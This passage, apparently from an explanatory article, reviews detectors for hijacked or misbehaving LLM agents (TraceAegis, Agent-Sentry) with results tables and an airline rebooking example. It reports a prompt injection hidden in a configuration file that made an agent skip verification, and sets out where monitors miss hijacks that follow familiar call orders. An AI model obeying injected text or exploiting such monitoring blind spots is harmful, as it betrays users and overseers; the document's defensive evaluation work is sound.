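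2. It splits each run into short sequences that follow these levels. A visit to two departments becomes two sequences.
3. A language model summarizes when each sequence normally occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics.
4. In a new run, TraceAegis flags any sequence it hasn't seen before. If all of them are familiar, a language model checks whether the usual conditions hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

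The researchers tested it on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits a company's purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls, and half had a familiar order but the wrong content. The results below are for the language model DeepSeek-V3. The false alarm rates follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Result | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
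| Abnormal runs caught by the model alone | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Abnormal runs caught with TraceAegis | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged with TraceAegis | About 3% | About 7% |
| Missed runs with an unfamiliar order | 9 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Missed runs with a familiar order | 2 of 150 | 20 of 150 |

Splitting runs into short sequences accounts for much of the improvement. Without that step, F1 in the clinic test fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the model's summaries mixed the rules for several departments together.

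Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's testers attacked the agent. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with manipulated sequences. The paper gives no false alarm rate for this test.

### What it would miss

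TraceAegis's main weakness seems to be missing errors when the agent calls its tools in a familiar order. In the 20 purchasing runs it missed, the agent did so but sent the request to the wrong place. For example, a supplier audit, which is a service, went to the equipment division. A hijacked booking for a stranger could look just as ordinary. TraceAegis also can't detect a thief who uses Ana's credential to buy a normal ticket.

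It could also raise false alarms when an honest agent does something new. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs labeled templates for each scenario. If the airline added a step to its rebooking process, it would need new examples of normal runs. Abnormal runs are also rare in practice. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, even the clinic's 3% would mean about 35 false alarms for each real one.

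Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined the evaluations of eleven such detectors. They found that about half of TraceAegis's test cases were anomalies and that its evaluation didn't test it under changed conditions. They also trained other detectors on one collection of agent runs, and none of these did better than chance on a second collection.

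A language model with no training on either collection compared each action with the user's request. It did much better on the second collection, with an AUROC of 0.93. This suggests that the airline should compare an agent's actions with its mandate first and with its habits second. But if 2% of runs were hijacked, about nine in ten alerts from a freely downloadable model would still be false.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) combines both comparisons. It checks a proposed action against past legitimate runs, then checks whether sensitive values come from trusted sources. If those checks are inconclusive, it uses a language model to judge whether the action fits the user's request. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. It doesn't cover ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several bills.

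The airline could use this method on its rebooking agent because it has that agent's instructions and full log. For Ana's agent, it has only the requests that reach its systems and any limits she signed, so her agent's operator would have to do most of the monitoring. Agent-Sentry checks an action before it happens, while TraceAegis judges a recorded sequence of calls, so a TraceAegis alert may come after the agent has changed a ticket. The airline would then need a way to reverse the change.
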